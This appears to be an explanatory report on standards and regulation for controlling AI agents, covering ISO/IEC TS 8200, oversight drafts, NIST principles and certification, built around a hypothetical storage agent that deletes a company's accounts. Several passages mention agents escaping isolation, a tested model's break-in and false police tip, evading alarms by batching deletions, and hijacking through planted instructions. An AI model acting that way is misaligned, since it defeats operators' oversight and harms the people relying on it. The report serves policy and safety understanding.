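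On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They allege that the chief executives' public statements of support amounted to an illegal agreement, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite the July letter as an early sign of coordination. They object only to what they call "collective restraint", not to a company slowing down by itself. Even if the suit fails, it could make companies warier of discussing safety with one another.

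Amodei had anticipated the problem and written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI saw no need for one. Its top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was openly suspicious of companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption.

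Other current and former officials also doubted that companies needed special treatment, but left room for cooperation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concern. Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the agencies said properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law. The statement covers technical facts such as signs of an attack, and would not settle whether companies may agree on release dates.

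Most of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One suggested that a standards organisation could deal with safety concerns under current law. Another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber selected the experts and quoted them anonymously, so the survey is more useful for its arguments than as a measure of professional opinion.

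US law gives standards bodies some protection from antitrust suits. A 2004 amendment to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge a qualifying body's standards work by the rule of reason. To qualify, a body must run an open and balanced process. If it has also notified the authorities, it pays only actual damages when it loses a case, instead of the usual triple damages. But the amendment doesn't protect the companies that take part, and it doesn't cover agreements on prices or market shares.

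Antitrust is therefore a serious obstacle to a joint slowdown but a fairly small one to a control standard. Suppliers of storage agents could agree on how to test a stop mechanism while each still decided what to sell, when and at what price. They would run a much greater antitrust risk if they agreed that nobody would release a new agent until everyone had passed. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that legal uncertainty may still discourage even harmless cooperation. That uncertainty has probably grown since the Biden administration withdrew the agencies' guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on new guidance, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026).

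### Regulation and its rivals

A law can impose the penalty that a prisoner's dilemma calls for without requiring competitors to agree on anything. Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, proposed five elements for one:

- Developers would assess the risks before training a powerful model or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
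- Evaluators would work inside each leading developer.
- A powerful new model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successor.
- Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that some critics find this far too weak. Representative Greg Casar, for example, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

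Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that regulation would end up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain. His argument rests mainly on fixed costs. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as arguing that large developers with a single family of models can absorb such costs, while the many small firms that make custom models cannot. This argument has some merit. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. That is $200 million a year, more than many start-ups will ever earn, although a small company would presumably need a much smaller team.

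According to VandeHei and Allen, safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. This is a good argument against exempting every small firm, but it doesn't make compliance cheaper. Amodei answers a different part of Sacks's case. He argues that only a law can cover everyone, because voluntary restraint leaves out companies that refuse to cooperate.

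Legislators can reduce the burden on small firms by making duties depend on size. The Frontier Act, a bill introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would base audits and assessments on a developer's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Scaling duties this way helps with fixed costs but may leave gaps, because a small supplier's storage agent can delete a company's only accounts as easily as a large supplier's can.

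Amodei and Sacks could both be right, since a rule that frees large developers from a prisoner's dilemma might also keep out new competitors. Whether it does depends largely on its design. A requirement to host a permanent team of evaluators would favour the largest companies. A newcomer could much more easily afford a published test that any supplier could run on its own agent, with an outside assessor repeating a sample of the tests.

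## Why have standards bodies not settled the matter?

Standards bodies usually write the published tests that any supplier can run, and some have been working on human oversight of AI for years. The two most relevant projects, one international and one European, were unfinished in mid-2026. Part of the delay comes from the ordinary rules for making a standard, which give many parties a chance to object.

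### How a standard is made

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI. Its voting members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and BSI in Britain. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC have had their own joint committee, JTC 21, since 2021. Companies, universities and campaign groups mostly take part by sending experts through a national body.

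A typical standard goes through six stages:

1. A member proposes a project, and the others vote on whether to start it.
2. A working group of experts writes a draft.
3. The committee's members comment, and the experts revise the draft until it has broad support.
4. In the "enquiry", national bodies collect comments from the public and vote on the draft.
5. Members vote yes or no on the final text. ISO can skip this vote if the enquiry led to no technical changes.
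6. The standards body publishes the document.

European harmonised standards face extra checks. CEN examines whether a draft is suitable before sending it to enquiry, and the European Commission assesses the finished text before citing it in the Official Journal.

ISO and IEC aim for consensus, which they define as general agreement without sustained opposition from any important group on a substantial issue. Consensus doesn't require unanimity, but a minority can still block a draft. An ISO draft fails at the enquiry stage if fewer than two-thirds of the committee's voting members support it, or if more than a quarter of all votes are against it.

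Suppose 30 national bodies vote on a rule for approval steps. Twelve insist that an agent must wait until a person consents. Ten want the ten-minute objection window to count as well, because their software firms already sell it. The other eight would accept either rule. A draft that requires consent gets 20 votes for and 10 against, and fails because a third of the votes are negative. A draft that also allows the window gets 18 for and 12 against, and fails too. All 30 might vote for a draft that gives people "an appropriate opportunity to intervene", but two assessors could still disagree about the storage agent.

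However, a harmonised standard can't be too vague, because companies that follow it gain legal protection. The Commission reviewed JTC 21's working draft on cybersecurity and asked for so many improvements that the drafters began a comprehensive rewrite, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) runs for JTC 21's group on participation. Drafters therefore need wording loose enough for the national bodies to accept and precise enough for the Commission, and finding it takes time.

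### Two standards on human oversight

The international project ISO/IEC 42105 will offer guidance on human oversight. Its committee ballot began on December 20, 2024, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*. The enquiry opened 11 months later, and DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) invited German comments until February 16, 2026. The document had reached final production by June, but BSI's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), the British catalogue entry, still listed only the November draft.

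The structure of the planned European standard has changed several times. In December 2025, JTC 21 planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in one document, prEN 18229-1 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard), and expected to send it to enquiry on January 23. In mid-February, *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German engineering association VDE, still treated prEN 18229-1 as the document that would cover oversight. By March 11, the Serbian standards body ISS (2026) had opened a project to adopt a separate part 3 on transparency and oversight. Transparency later moved to part 2, leaving only oversight in part 3.

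| Date | International guidance | European standard |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. |
| December 2024 | The committee ballot opens. | |
| April and August 2025 | | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline and then an extended one. |
| November 2025 | The enquiry opens. | |
| January 2026 | | The planned enquiry date for the combined draft passes. |
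| May 2026 | | Part 1, now about logging only, goes to enquiry. |
| June 2026 | The document is in final production. | |
| August to October 2026 | | Germany holds its enquiry on part 3, human oversight. |

BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the British draft for comment, is dated July 30. The German enquiry in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) ran from August 7 to October 7. The Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité lists all three parts of prEN 18229 as still under development, though it lists another AI Act standard, on quality management, as published.

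The catalogue entry for CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists May 30, 2027 as the forecast publication date for part 1, a year after its enquiry began. As a rough estimate, the oversight standard would appear around August 2027 if it moved at the same pace. Part 1 also depends on three other documents for some of its requirements. These cover quality management, risk management and logging, and all three were unfinished when part 1 went to enquiry. In late 2025 the risk management drafters were still working through more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions.

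### A skipped vote and a later deadline

CEN and CENELEC knew early on that they were running late. In April 2025, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) warned of delays but still expected drafts to enter public consultation that summer. ETUC reported that on September 30 the technical board stopped registering new AI projects unconnected to the Commission's request, even though it accepted that some of them met a market need. The pause let experts concentrate on the overdue drafts, but anyone proposing a separate European standard for ordinary business agents would have had to wait.

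In mid-October the boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also agreed to skip the final vote on a standard if its enquiry was positive. Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next edition. If someone pointed out in the enquiry that the oversight standard's wording allowed careless approvals, companies could still gain legal protection from the first edition while the committee worked on a correction.

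The standards were meant to be ready by the last quarter of 2026. In October the Commission cited the first one, EN 18286, which covers quality management. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that providers who implement it are presumed to meet Article 17 of the AI Act. Article 17 covers a provider's internal procedures, so following EN 18286 creates no presumption that anyone can effectively oversee the provider's system.

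The EU has postponed the duties that the standards are meant to support. Most rules for high-risk systems would have applied from August 2026. They will now apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, says the amending law cites the delay in preparing standards as one reason.

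This reason has some merit. A provider may comply without a standard, but it would have to decide for itself what counts as effective oversight and defend that decision to regulators. The Commission first proposed that the duties begin only once standards and other support were ready. That would have given companies that disliked the duties a reason to prolong the drafting, at least until a final cut-off date. The law's fixed dates avoid this problem, but they leave little room for further delay. If the oversight standard did appear in August 2027, providers would have about four months to apply it.

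The gap is larger for general-purpose models, such as the one behind the storage agent. By October 2026 the Commission had not even requested harmonised standards for them. It points developers to its Code of Practice, which does not create the same legal presumption.

### Who takes part

About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to ETUC. They included representatives of consumers, trade unions, small businesses and several non-profit groups. CEN and CENELEC call this the widest participation European AI standardisation has ever had.

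In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the conduct of EU institutions, that a few large companies dominate the standards work. It wanted the European Commission to publish experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings, and to make consultants name their clients. The Commission replied to the Ombudsman that standardisation is a private activity based on consensus and that it had no power to interfere in technical content. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, but the Commission had earlier told the group that it held no documents showing which organisations the experts worked for.

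That makes the claim of corporate dominance hard to confirm or refute. Counting participants would not settle it either, because an expert whose employer pays for full-time work can influence a draft more than several volunteers who attend a few meetings a year.

In April 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho (2026), called for a meeting to explore whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency from standards bodies. In the decision of November 25, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission properly reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but also encouraged it to press standards bodies for more openness. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)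 made this request public two days later.

Trade unions describe a more practical problem. ETUC can attend JTC 21's meetings, but unions can vote only through the national bodies. At a January 2026 event, ETUC said it does not have an expert for each of the 34 national members (CEN and CENELEC, 2026). It can also submit a formal opinion on a draft, a right it called "nice to have" but with "limited teeth".

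The Commission blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. That explanation fits the decision to rely on a small group of experienced drafters, but the decision also gives newcomers less influence over the text. Consumer groups and unions would probably gain more from money to hire experts than from extra committee seats.

### The American initiative

The United States has taken a quicker and less formal route. In February 2026 NIST launched a programme to encourage industry-led standards for agents, support open-source protocols, and fund research on agents' security and identity. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, NIST warned that companies might face a fragmented market unless agents were trusted and had common ways to connect. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted that NIST's documents are not binding but often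 influence what large customers and regulators expect.

Over the spring, NIST collected comments on agent security, barriers to adoption, and ways to identify agents and control their access. The last topic drew more than 600 responses. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on October 27, sets out ten principles based partly on those responses. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the main ideas. Each agent should have its own identity, which others can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

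These principles would help the storage company a good deal. If the agent had its own identity, the company could cancel the agent's access without locking out the engineer, and an auditor could tell which of them deleted the accounts. But NIST published the principles in a blog post, without a test or a pass mark, and acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet all ten. It plans demonstrations and then a detailed practice guide.

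A second document from October is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA. It came out of the White House's AI Action Plan, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Its ten voluntary practices are meant mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and cover technical limits, monitoring, shutdown, checks before a restart, and reporting.

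The document also defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight, when neither the operator nor an attacker directed it to do so. The storage agent would probably meet this definition if it split its deletions into small batches to avoid an alarm. It would not if it obeyed instructions that an outsider had planted in a document, although that might well count as a loss of control under the EU's Code of Practice. A company that reported incidents under both definitions would have to classify them twice.

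NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST now plans to update its general advice on responding to security incidents. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants warned that agents may fail faster than people can react.

NIST took about eight months to go from a concept paper to its ten principles. ISO/IEC 42105 took more than twice as long to go from committee ballot to final production. NIST saved time because it didn't need votes from national bodies, but other countries had no formal say in the result and have no duty to follow it.

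### Rival programmes and China

China's committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, has shown that a standards body can set pass marks quickly. It published security requirements for generative AI services in February 2024, less than five months after releasing a draft, and a national standard based on them followed in April 2025. Under the 2024 requirements, a model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. A test of approval steps would need two similar limits.

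TC260 had an easier task, partly because it answers to one government and does not need dozens of countries to agree. It was also testing what a model writes, which an assessor can check against a list, rather than whether a person can stop an agent in time. The list includes content that the Chinese state forbids for political reasons, so other countries could copy the test's format but would be unlikely to adopt its answers. TC260 and its partners have gone little further than others on loss of control. The second version of their AI safety framework, from September 2025, includes the risk but sets no pass mark for controlling an agent.

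Governments also treat standards as a source of power, and the United States and the European Union each want the common standard to be their own. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* includes "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" among its aims. Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană propune modernizarea standardizării europene, piatră de temelie a pieței unice* quotes Stéphane Séjourné, a vice-president of the European Commission, as arguing that whoever sets standards shapes future markets, and that Europe should keep setting the rules instead of following those designed elsewhere.

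Even the terminology is diverging. Following an executive order of September 2026, US agencies write "super intelligence" where ISO and IEC write "artificial intelligence". NIST's incident document therefore uses "SI agents" for much the same systems that others call "AI agents". Readers can easily translate between the terms, but contracts and software that depend on exact wording will need more care.

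Rivalry has not stopped technical cooperation. China, the United States and many European countries all belong to the ISO/IEC committee on AI, and the European logging draft relies partly on that committee's logging standard. Cooperation is harder when a standard has to support a particular law. ISO/IEC already had a management standard for AI, but it did not cover everything the AI Act requires of providers' quality management, so JTC 21 wrote EN 18286. Rivalry and legal differences therefore better explain why several standards coexist than why the European one is late.

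### What slowness buys

The best argument for a slow process is that harmonised standards have legal effects, so the people they affect should have a say. *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, from the EESC, an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, calls inclusiveness essential to a legitimate system. It also says that standards must not regulate working conditions. That rule is hard to apply to human oversight, because overseeing an AI system is part of someone's job. Anthropic's testers refused far fewer dangerous commands after reviewing 50 requests, so a committee might sensibly limit how many requests an engineer reviews in a day. But such a limit is also a working condition, which unions would expect to negotiate with employers.

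A slow process does not by itself make a standard legitimate, because it favours organisations that can pay experts to attend for years. The October 2025 decision also removed some of the benefit of a slow process by allowing standards to be published before drafters had answered every comment.

A second argument is that early standards can entrench bad practice. A committee writing rules in 2025 might have treated an isolated test environment as sufficient protection. OpenAI stopped relying on isolation alone only after its agents escaped in July 2026. NIST and the security agencies also expect new technical solutions to keep changing how developers carry out their ten practices.

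This argument is strong for tests of human attention or of a model's hidden behaviour, where the measures are still poor. It is much weaker for credentials, recovery periods and logs, which computer engineers have used for decades. The European logging draft already has a fairly exact rule on how long to keep logs. If harm would be irreversible, providers must keep them until someone could identify the harm and trace its cause. The lost accounts would probably fall outside this rule, because the draft counts property damage as harm only if it can lead to injury or interfere with fundamental rights.

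In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms that it expects to cut the average time for a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. Four years is still a long time for this subject, since ChatGPT came out only about four years before the proposal. Another part of the proposal, which may matter more for agents, would let companies use interim results to help show that they comply while a full standard is still in development. A committee could then publish definitions of an approval and a safe stop first, along with rules for credentials, and spend longer on how to test whether an engineer is paying attention.

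## What do the existing technical standards on control require?

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), known as TS 8200, already defines a safe stop, so a definition does not have to wait for the European reforms. TS 8200 is a technical specification, which ISO uses for subjects that are still developing, and it deals more directly with control than the other four candidates do. Two of those cover human oversight, one covers how a company manages its AI, and one is a private certification standard for agents.

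How much each document requires depends largely on its verbs. In ISO and European standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility, and an assessor can fail a company only for not meeting a requirement.

### A vocabulary for stopping

Suppose the storage agent is permanently deleting a backup folder of 600 files, which holds the only copy of the company's old accounts. After it has deleted 240 files, an alarm goes off and the engineer steps in. TS 8200 has a term for almost everything that happens next.

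| Term | Meaning in TS 8200 | In the storage agent's run |
|---|---|---|
| System state | A stage or phase of the system's operation | Listing files, waiting for consent, deleting, or stopped |
| Safe state | A state that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control | Stopped, with every file either intact or recoverable |
| Control point | A part of the system's interface where a controller can apply a control | The pause button, the agent's credentials, and the box for editing its plan |
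| Span of control | The control points that serve a particular purpose | For an emergency stop, the pause button and the credentials |
| Engagement of control | A controller takes over a set of control points | The engineer opens the console, and the software confirms who is now in charge |
| Transfer of control | The controller changes | The automatic alarm system hands over to the engineer |
| Disengagement of control | A controller releases a set of control points | The alarm system gives up its control points during the handover, and the engineer does the same afterwards |
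| Cost of control | The resources that a control uses up, and its external effects | The engineer's time, the delayed savings and a half-deleted folder |

These definitions come from the final text. The public draft, ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2023), described the cost of control more clumsily, as resources spent and "effects to the external", but defined the other terms the same way.

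A transfer of control only hands over the control points, and the new controller still has to use them to stop the agent. If the agent is deleting ten files a second and the handover takes 20 seconds, it will delete another 200 before the engineer can press pause.

Halting the agent does not necessarily make it safe, either. The company has now lost 440 files from its only set of accounts, which is an unwanted consequence, and if nobody can recover them, the agent has no safe state left to reach. This is true even though the agent was following its instructions, because under ISO/IEC a system's safety does not depend on whether it does its job as specified. Uncertain states also count as unsafe, so the engineer has to treat any file that may be gone as lost.

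TS 8200 also defines an atomic operation, which either happens completely or does not happen at all. If the storage system deleted folders atomically, a stop before the end would leave all 600 files in place. Database engineers have used this technique for decades. But atomic deletion would not help an engineer who issued the stop a second too late, so the company would still want a recovery period.

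ISO/IEC recommends that designers choose observable states that last long enough to test. This is fairly easy for the software around the model, where an engineer can define and log a state such as "waiting for consent". It is much harder for the model itself. ISO/IEC concedes that systems based on deep learning can always have states that nobody has identified, which could include a misunderstanding about which files matter.

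### Who counts as a controller

Under TS 8200, an AI system is controllable if it can show a controller its state well enough for the controller to act, and if it can accept and carry out the controller's instructions. The storage agent would fail the first condition if its screen showed only "optimising storage" throughout the deletion. It would fail the second if the engineer could watch the deletion but had no working way to interrupt it.

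ISO/IEC deliberately leaves open who or what the controller is, defining it as an "authorized human or another external agent". The storage company could therefore meet both conditions by having one AI system supervise another, even if no employee could stop either system.

A definition that required a human controller would exclude some of the most dependable stop mechanisms, such as a monitoring program that can stop a run at any hour, as OpenAI's Control Room allows. But the broader definition means that a system can comply with TS 8200 without being under human control. ISO/IEC describes controllability only as a technical prerequisite of human oversight.

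The definition also leaves unclear whether the "external agent" has to be authorised, which a common standard could fix by moving one word. If authorisation isn't required, an attacker's program that takes over the storage agent is also a controller, and an agent that promptly obeyed hijackers would look highly controllable.

TS 8200 is more helpful on where to put the controls. It treats the part that exercises control as a separate system from the AI it controls. OpenAI built Control Room on the same principle.

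### Levels and tests

One clause of TS 8200 sets out requirements, including additional ones for systems that continue to learn, and another covers levels of controllability. The introduction describes a spectrum from no external control to direct control. This spectrum differs from the scales of autonomy because an agent can do all its work alone and still be easy to stop. The storage agent that runs overnight would be at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale of autonomy, but the company might be able to halt it within seconds.

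The last clauses cover verification and validation. In engineering, verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its actual use. TS 8200 divides verification tests into functional and non-functional ones. For the storage agent, a functional test might check whether the pause button stops a deletion, and a non-functional test might measure how long that takes. TS 8200 also has a clause on retrospective validation and two annexes with examples of the documents testers should produce.

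The result of such a test can depend on when the tester presses the button. Suppose the agent moves one file every ten seconds, and a design fault means that for 0.2 seconds of each move no complete copy exists. A stop at a random moment falls in that gap 2% of the time. The chance that 100 random stops all miss it is

0.98^100 ≈ 0.13

so a tester would overlook the fault about one time in eight. A tester who deliberately stopped the agent during the gap would find it at the first attempt. A common test would therefore have to specify the most dangerous moments to stop an agent, as well as the number of trials.

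### Giving people time to step in

ISO/IEC describes 42105 as an extension of TS 8200 that gives guidance on human control and monitoring for all types of organisation and every stage of a system's life. It could therefore recommend that the storage company put a named person in charge of the stop button. But because it is guidance, the company could ignore that recommendation without failing any requirement.

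The European draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is stricter. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework. Part 3*, it contains requirements as well as guidance and is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. The companion draft on logging gives an idea of how such requirements are worded. It uses "shall" for the basic duty to record events automatically and for the provider's duty to decide how traceable its system must be.

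DIN's table of contents for the oversight draft lists clauses on the timeframe for a reaction, on overload, and on what to do when real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Another clause covers tests for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. General policies on oversight tend to leave out these practical problems.

The timeframe matters a great deal for the storage agent. An intervention can work only if

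time until the harm is irreversible > time to notice + time to decide + time to stop

Suppose the agent deletes 41 folders, one every two seconds, so that all are gone after 82 seconds. An alarm goes off after 20 seconds, the engineer needs three minutes to understand the problem, and the stop takes another 35 seconds. The total is 235 seconds, too late to save any folders. The company can improve this result without making the engineer faster. If it limits the agent to one folder every ten seconds, the engineer saves 18 of the 41. If it keeps deleted folders recoverable for 30 days, the engineer can save them all.

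The draft has three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. None of these titles describes an approval step, in which the agent waits for consent before it acts. The closest heading in the contents list refers to the technical prevention of unreviewed results, but it falls under the clauses on remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage. The general clauses might still allow approval steps for other systems. But if those clauses don't mention approval steps, the standard will give little guidance on one of the most useful controls for irreversible actions.

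Four intervention functions have their own clauses: disregard, override, reverse and transition to a safe state. The storage agent's engineer could disregard a suggested deletion, override the agent's choice of folder, restore a folder it had deleted, or bring the agent to a safe halt. Reversal is possible only if the system keeps something to restore, so a firm requirement to support reversal would force many suppliers to add recovery periods.

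The clause on automation bias will be the hardest to write well. Langer and colleagues cite this bias as an example of a psychological factor that assessors struggle to turn into a testable requirement. Anthropic's planted commands are one possible way to test for it. A weaker clause might accept a training record instead.

Even a strong final version would not automatically protect the lost accounts, because the AI Act's high-risk rules probably don't cover the storage agent. A supplier of storage agents could still follow the standard voluntarily, since it is not specific to any sector.

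### A certificate for the company

Standards use "control" in two senses that are easy to confuse. In TS 8200, it means watching what a system does and correcting it. In risk management, as ISO/IEC points out, it means an organisation's ability to influence or restrict activities that create risk. The "controls" in ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard, are mostly of the second kind, so a firm could put all its AI controls in place and still be unable to stop an agent.

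ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI. It became a European standard in March 2026 as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). According to *LAAF* (2026), its controls cover policy, roles, impact assessment, the AI system life cycle, data, transparency and third-party relationships. Independent certifiers accredited under national schemes can check whether an organisation complies.

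An audit of the storage company might find the following:

- The head of IT has signed a policy on the responsible use of agents.
- The company has assessed what could go wrong, and its list of risks includes the deletion of files that somebody still needs.
- To reduce this risk, it has instructed the agent never to delete anything important.
- The engineers have attended a course, and managers review the list of risks every quarter.

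The auditor interviews the engineer, samples the records and finds that the company does what its documents describe, so the company receives its certificate. But nobody has pressed the pause button during a deletion, so nobody knows that it takes effect only after the current folder has been deleted.

A demanding auditor might catch this, because the standard requires an organisation to evaluate whether its management system works. But ISO/IEC 42001 does not prescribe a stop mechanism or a test for one. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) observes that this standard and similar ones do not specify where a system should check an approval threshold, how it should block unsafe tool requests, or what evidence it must keep so that someone can replay a disputed action. The company also decides which of its activities the certificate covers, and can leave out controls if it justifies doing so.

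Anthropic, for example, received a certificate in January 2025, according to AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*. The break-in by Claude Opus 4.6 and the false tip to the Philadelphia police both happened during tests the following year. These incidents don't show that the certifier made a mistake, because the certificate may not have covered those tests and even a well-run organisation can have accidents. But a customer would have been wrong to take the certificate as evidence that Anthropic could promptly notice and stop a misbehaving agent.

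Nannini and colleagues see a deeper limitation in ISO's definition of risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act addresses harm to people outside the organisation. They conclude that ISO/IEC 42001 manages risks to the organisation itself. That seems a little too strong, since the standard also calls for impact assessments. For the storage agent, though, a focus on the organisation's own objectives is an advantage, because the company would lose its own accounts and the European drafts mostly don't cover that kind of loss.

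The certificate has some value to a buyer as evidence that somebody is responsible for the agent, that the company has considered what might go wrong, and that it has a routine for finding and correcting the cause of an accident. These routines correspond to the fourth function of control, answering for the result, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone can intervene in time.

### A certificate for the agent

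Nannini and colleagues explain that accreditation rules distinguish between certifying people, products and management systems. An assessor would have to examine the product to find out whether an agent stops when it should. ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2026), which gives international guidance on designing assessment schemes for AI systems, was still a draft in August.

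A private company, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), has moved faster, releasing AIUC-1 in mid-2025 as a certification standard specifically for agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, argues that agents need their own standard partly because their behaviour can change with the context, the tools available and the responses of other systems, so a single risk assessment soon goes out of date.

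AIUC-1 has six categories, which arc42's *AIUC-1* lists as data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Each contains numbered requirements, either mandatory or optional, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, and assessors test how the agent behaves as well as reading its documentation. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes an audit by BSI combined with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave. This combination is much closer to what the storage company needs than an audit of its management.

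One requirement, B006, is to "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions". It would clearly apply if a hijacker got the storage agent to delete the accounts, but less clearly if the agent deleted them by mistake. The engineer told the agent to cut the bill, and the company gave it credentials that permitted deletion, so a supplier could argue that the deletion was authorised. Two assessors would probably agree on this only if the company had written down which deletions the agent may make.

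*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) observes that AIUC-1 specifies what a supplier must achieve but not how to enforce it while the agent is running. A standard that prescribed one mechanism would date quickly and might favour one vendor. But leaving the mechanism open means that one supplier could try to meet B006 with an instruction to the model and another with restricted credentials. Adversarial tests should expose the weaker approach, but only if the testers are skilled enough.

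Joshi and colleagues built a prototype that enforces such rules outside the model. It intercepts each action, reduces it to who is requesting what action on which resource, and compares this with written rules. It blocks anything the rules do not permit, and also blocks the action if the check fails to run properly. The prototype can also attach a duty to a permission, such as allowing a software installation only if the agent notifies the head of security. In early measurements, each check took less than 10 milliseconds. At that speed, checking all 1,000 of the storage agent's daily actions would take about ten seconds, compared with more than eight hours for an engineer. Someone would still have to specify in the rules which folders matter, and the prototype does not yet verify credentials cryptographically.

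They also describe a problem that affects any certificate, which they call authority creep. Financial firms have introduced agents as cautious pilots and then relaxed the approval steps little by little, until the agents had far more power than anyone had decided to give them. The storage company might begin by requiring approval for every permanent deletion, then exempt folders over five years old, then those over two. No single change looks important, but the final agent is very different from the one the assessor tested.

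AIUC's independence is another concern. Arc42 cautions that AIUC-1 is the commercial initiative of a single small company, and AIUC itself approves the auditors, whereas certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 answer to national accreditation bodies. AIUC also offers insurance for agents, which gives it a reason to make the tests strict, because an insurer loses money when an agent it covers causes damage. But a company that earns money from certification also has a reason not to fail too many customers.

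### Legal force and uptake

All five documents are voluntary, but they differ in what happens to a company that follows or ignores them.

| Document | Legal force | Wording | Certification | Evidence of uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS 8200 | None, unless a contract or law refers to it | "Should" and "can" in its overview, with a separate clause on requirements | No established scheme | Adopted by Canada's standards body; ISO/IEC 42105 builds on it |
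| ISO/IEC 42105 | None, unless a contract or law refers to it | Guidance, so mainly "should" | Not suited to it | Too new to have any |
| prEN 18229-3 | None as a draft; a presumption of compliance if the EU cites the final version | Requirements and guidance, so "shall" and "should" | The AI Act has routes for self-assessment and outside assessment | None yet |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Mainly through contracts | "Shall" | Yes, by accredited certifiers | Certificates for Anthropic, IBM, UiPath and Changi Airport, among others |
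| AIUC-1 | Only through contracts | Mandatory and optional requirements | Yes, by auditors that AIUC approves | BSI offers the audit |

There is little evidence of uptake for any of these standards. CSA's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, the Canadian version of TS 8200, shows that a second standards body found TS 8200 useful, but not that any supplier has built an agent to it. *LAAF* describes the evidence for ISO/IEC 42001 as thin too, because accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025. A large certifier's decision to audit against AIUC-1 suggests that it expects demand, but doesn't show how many agents have passed.

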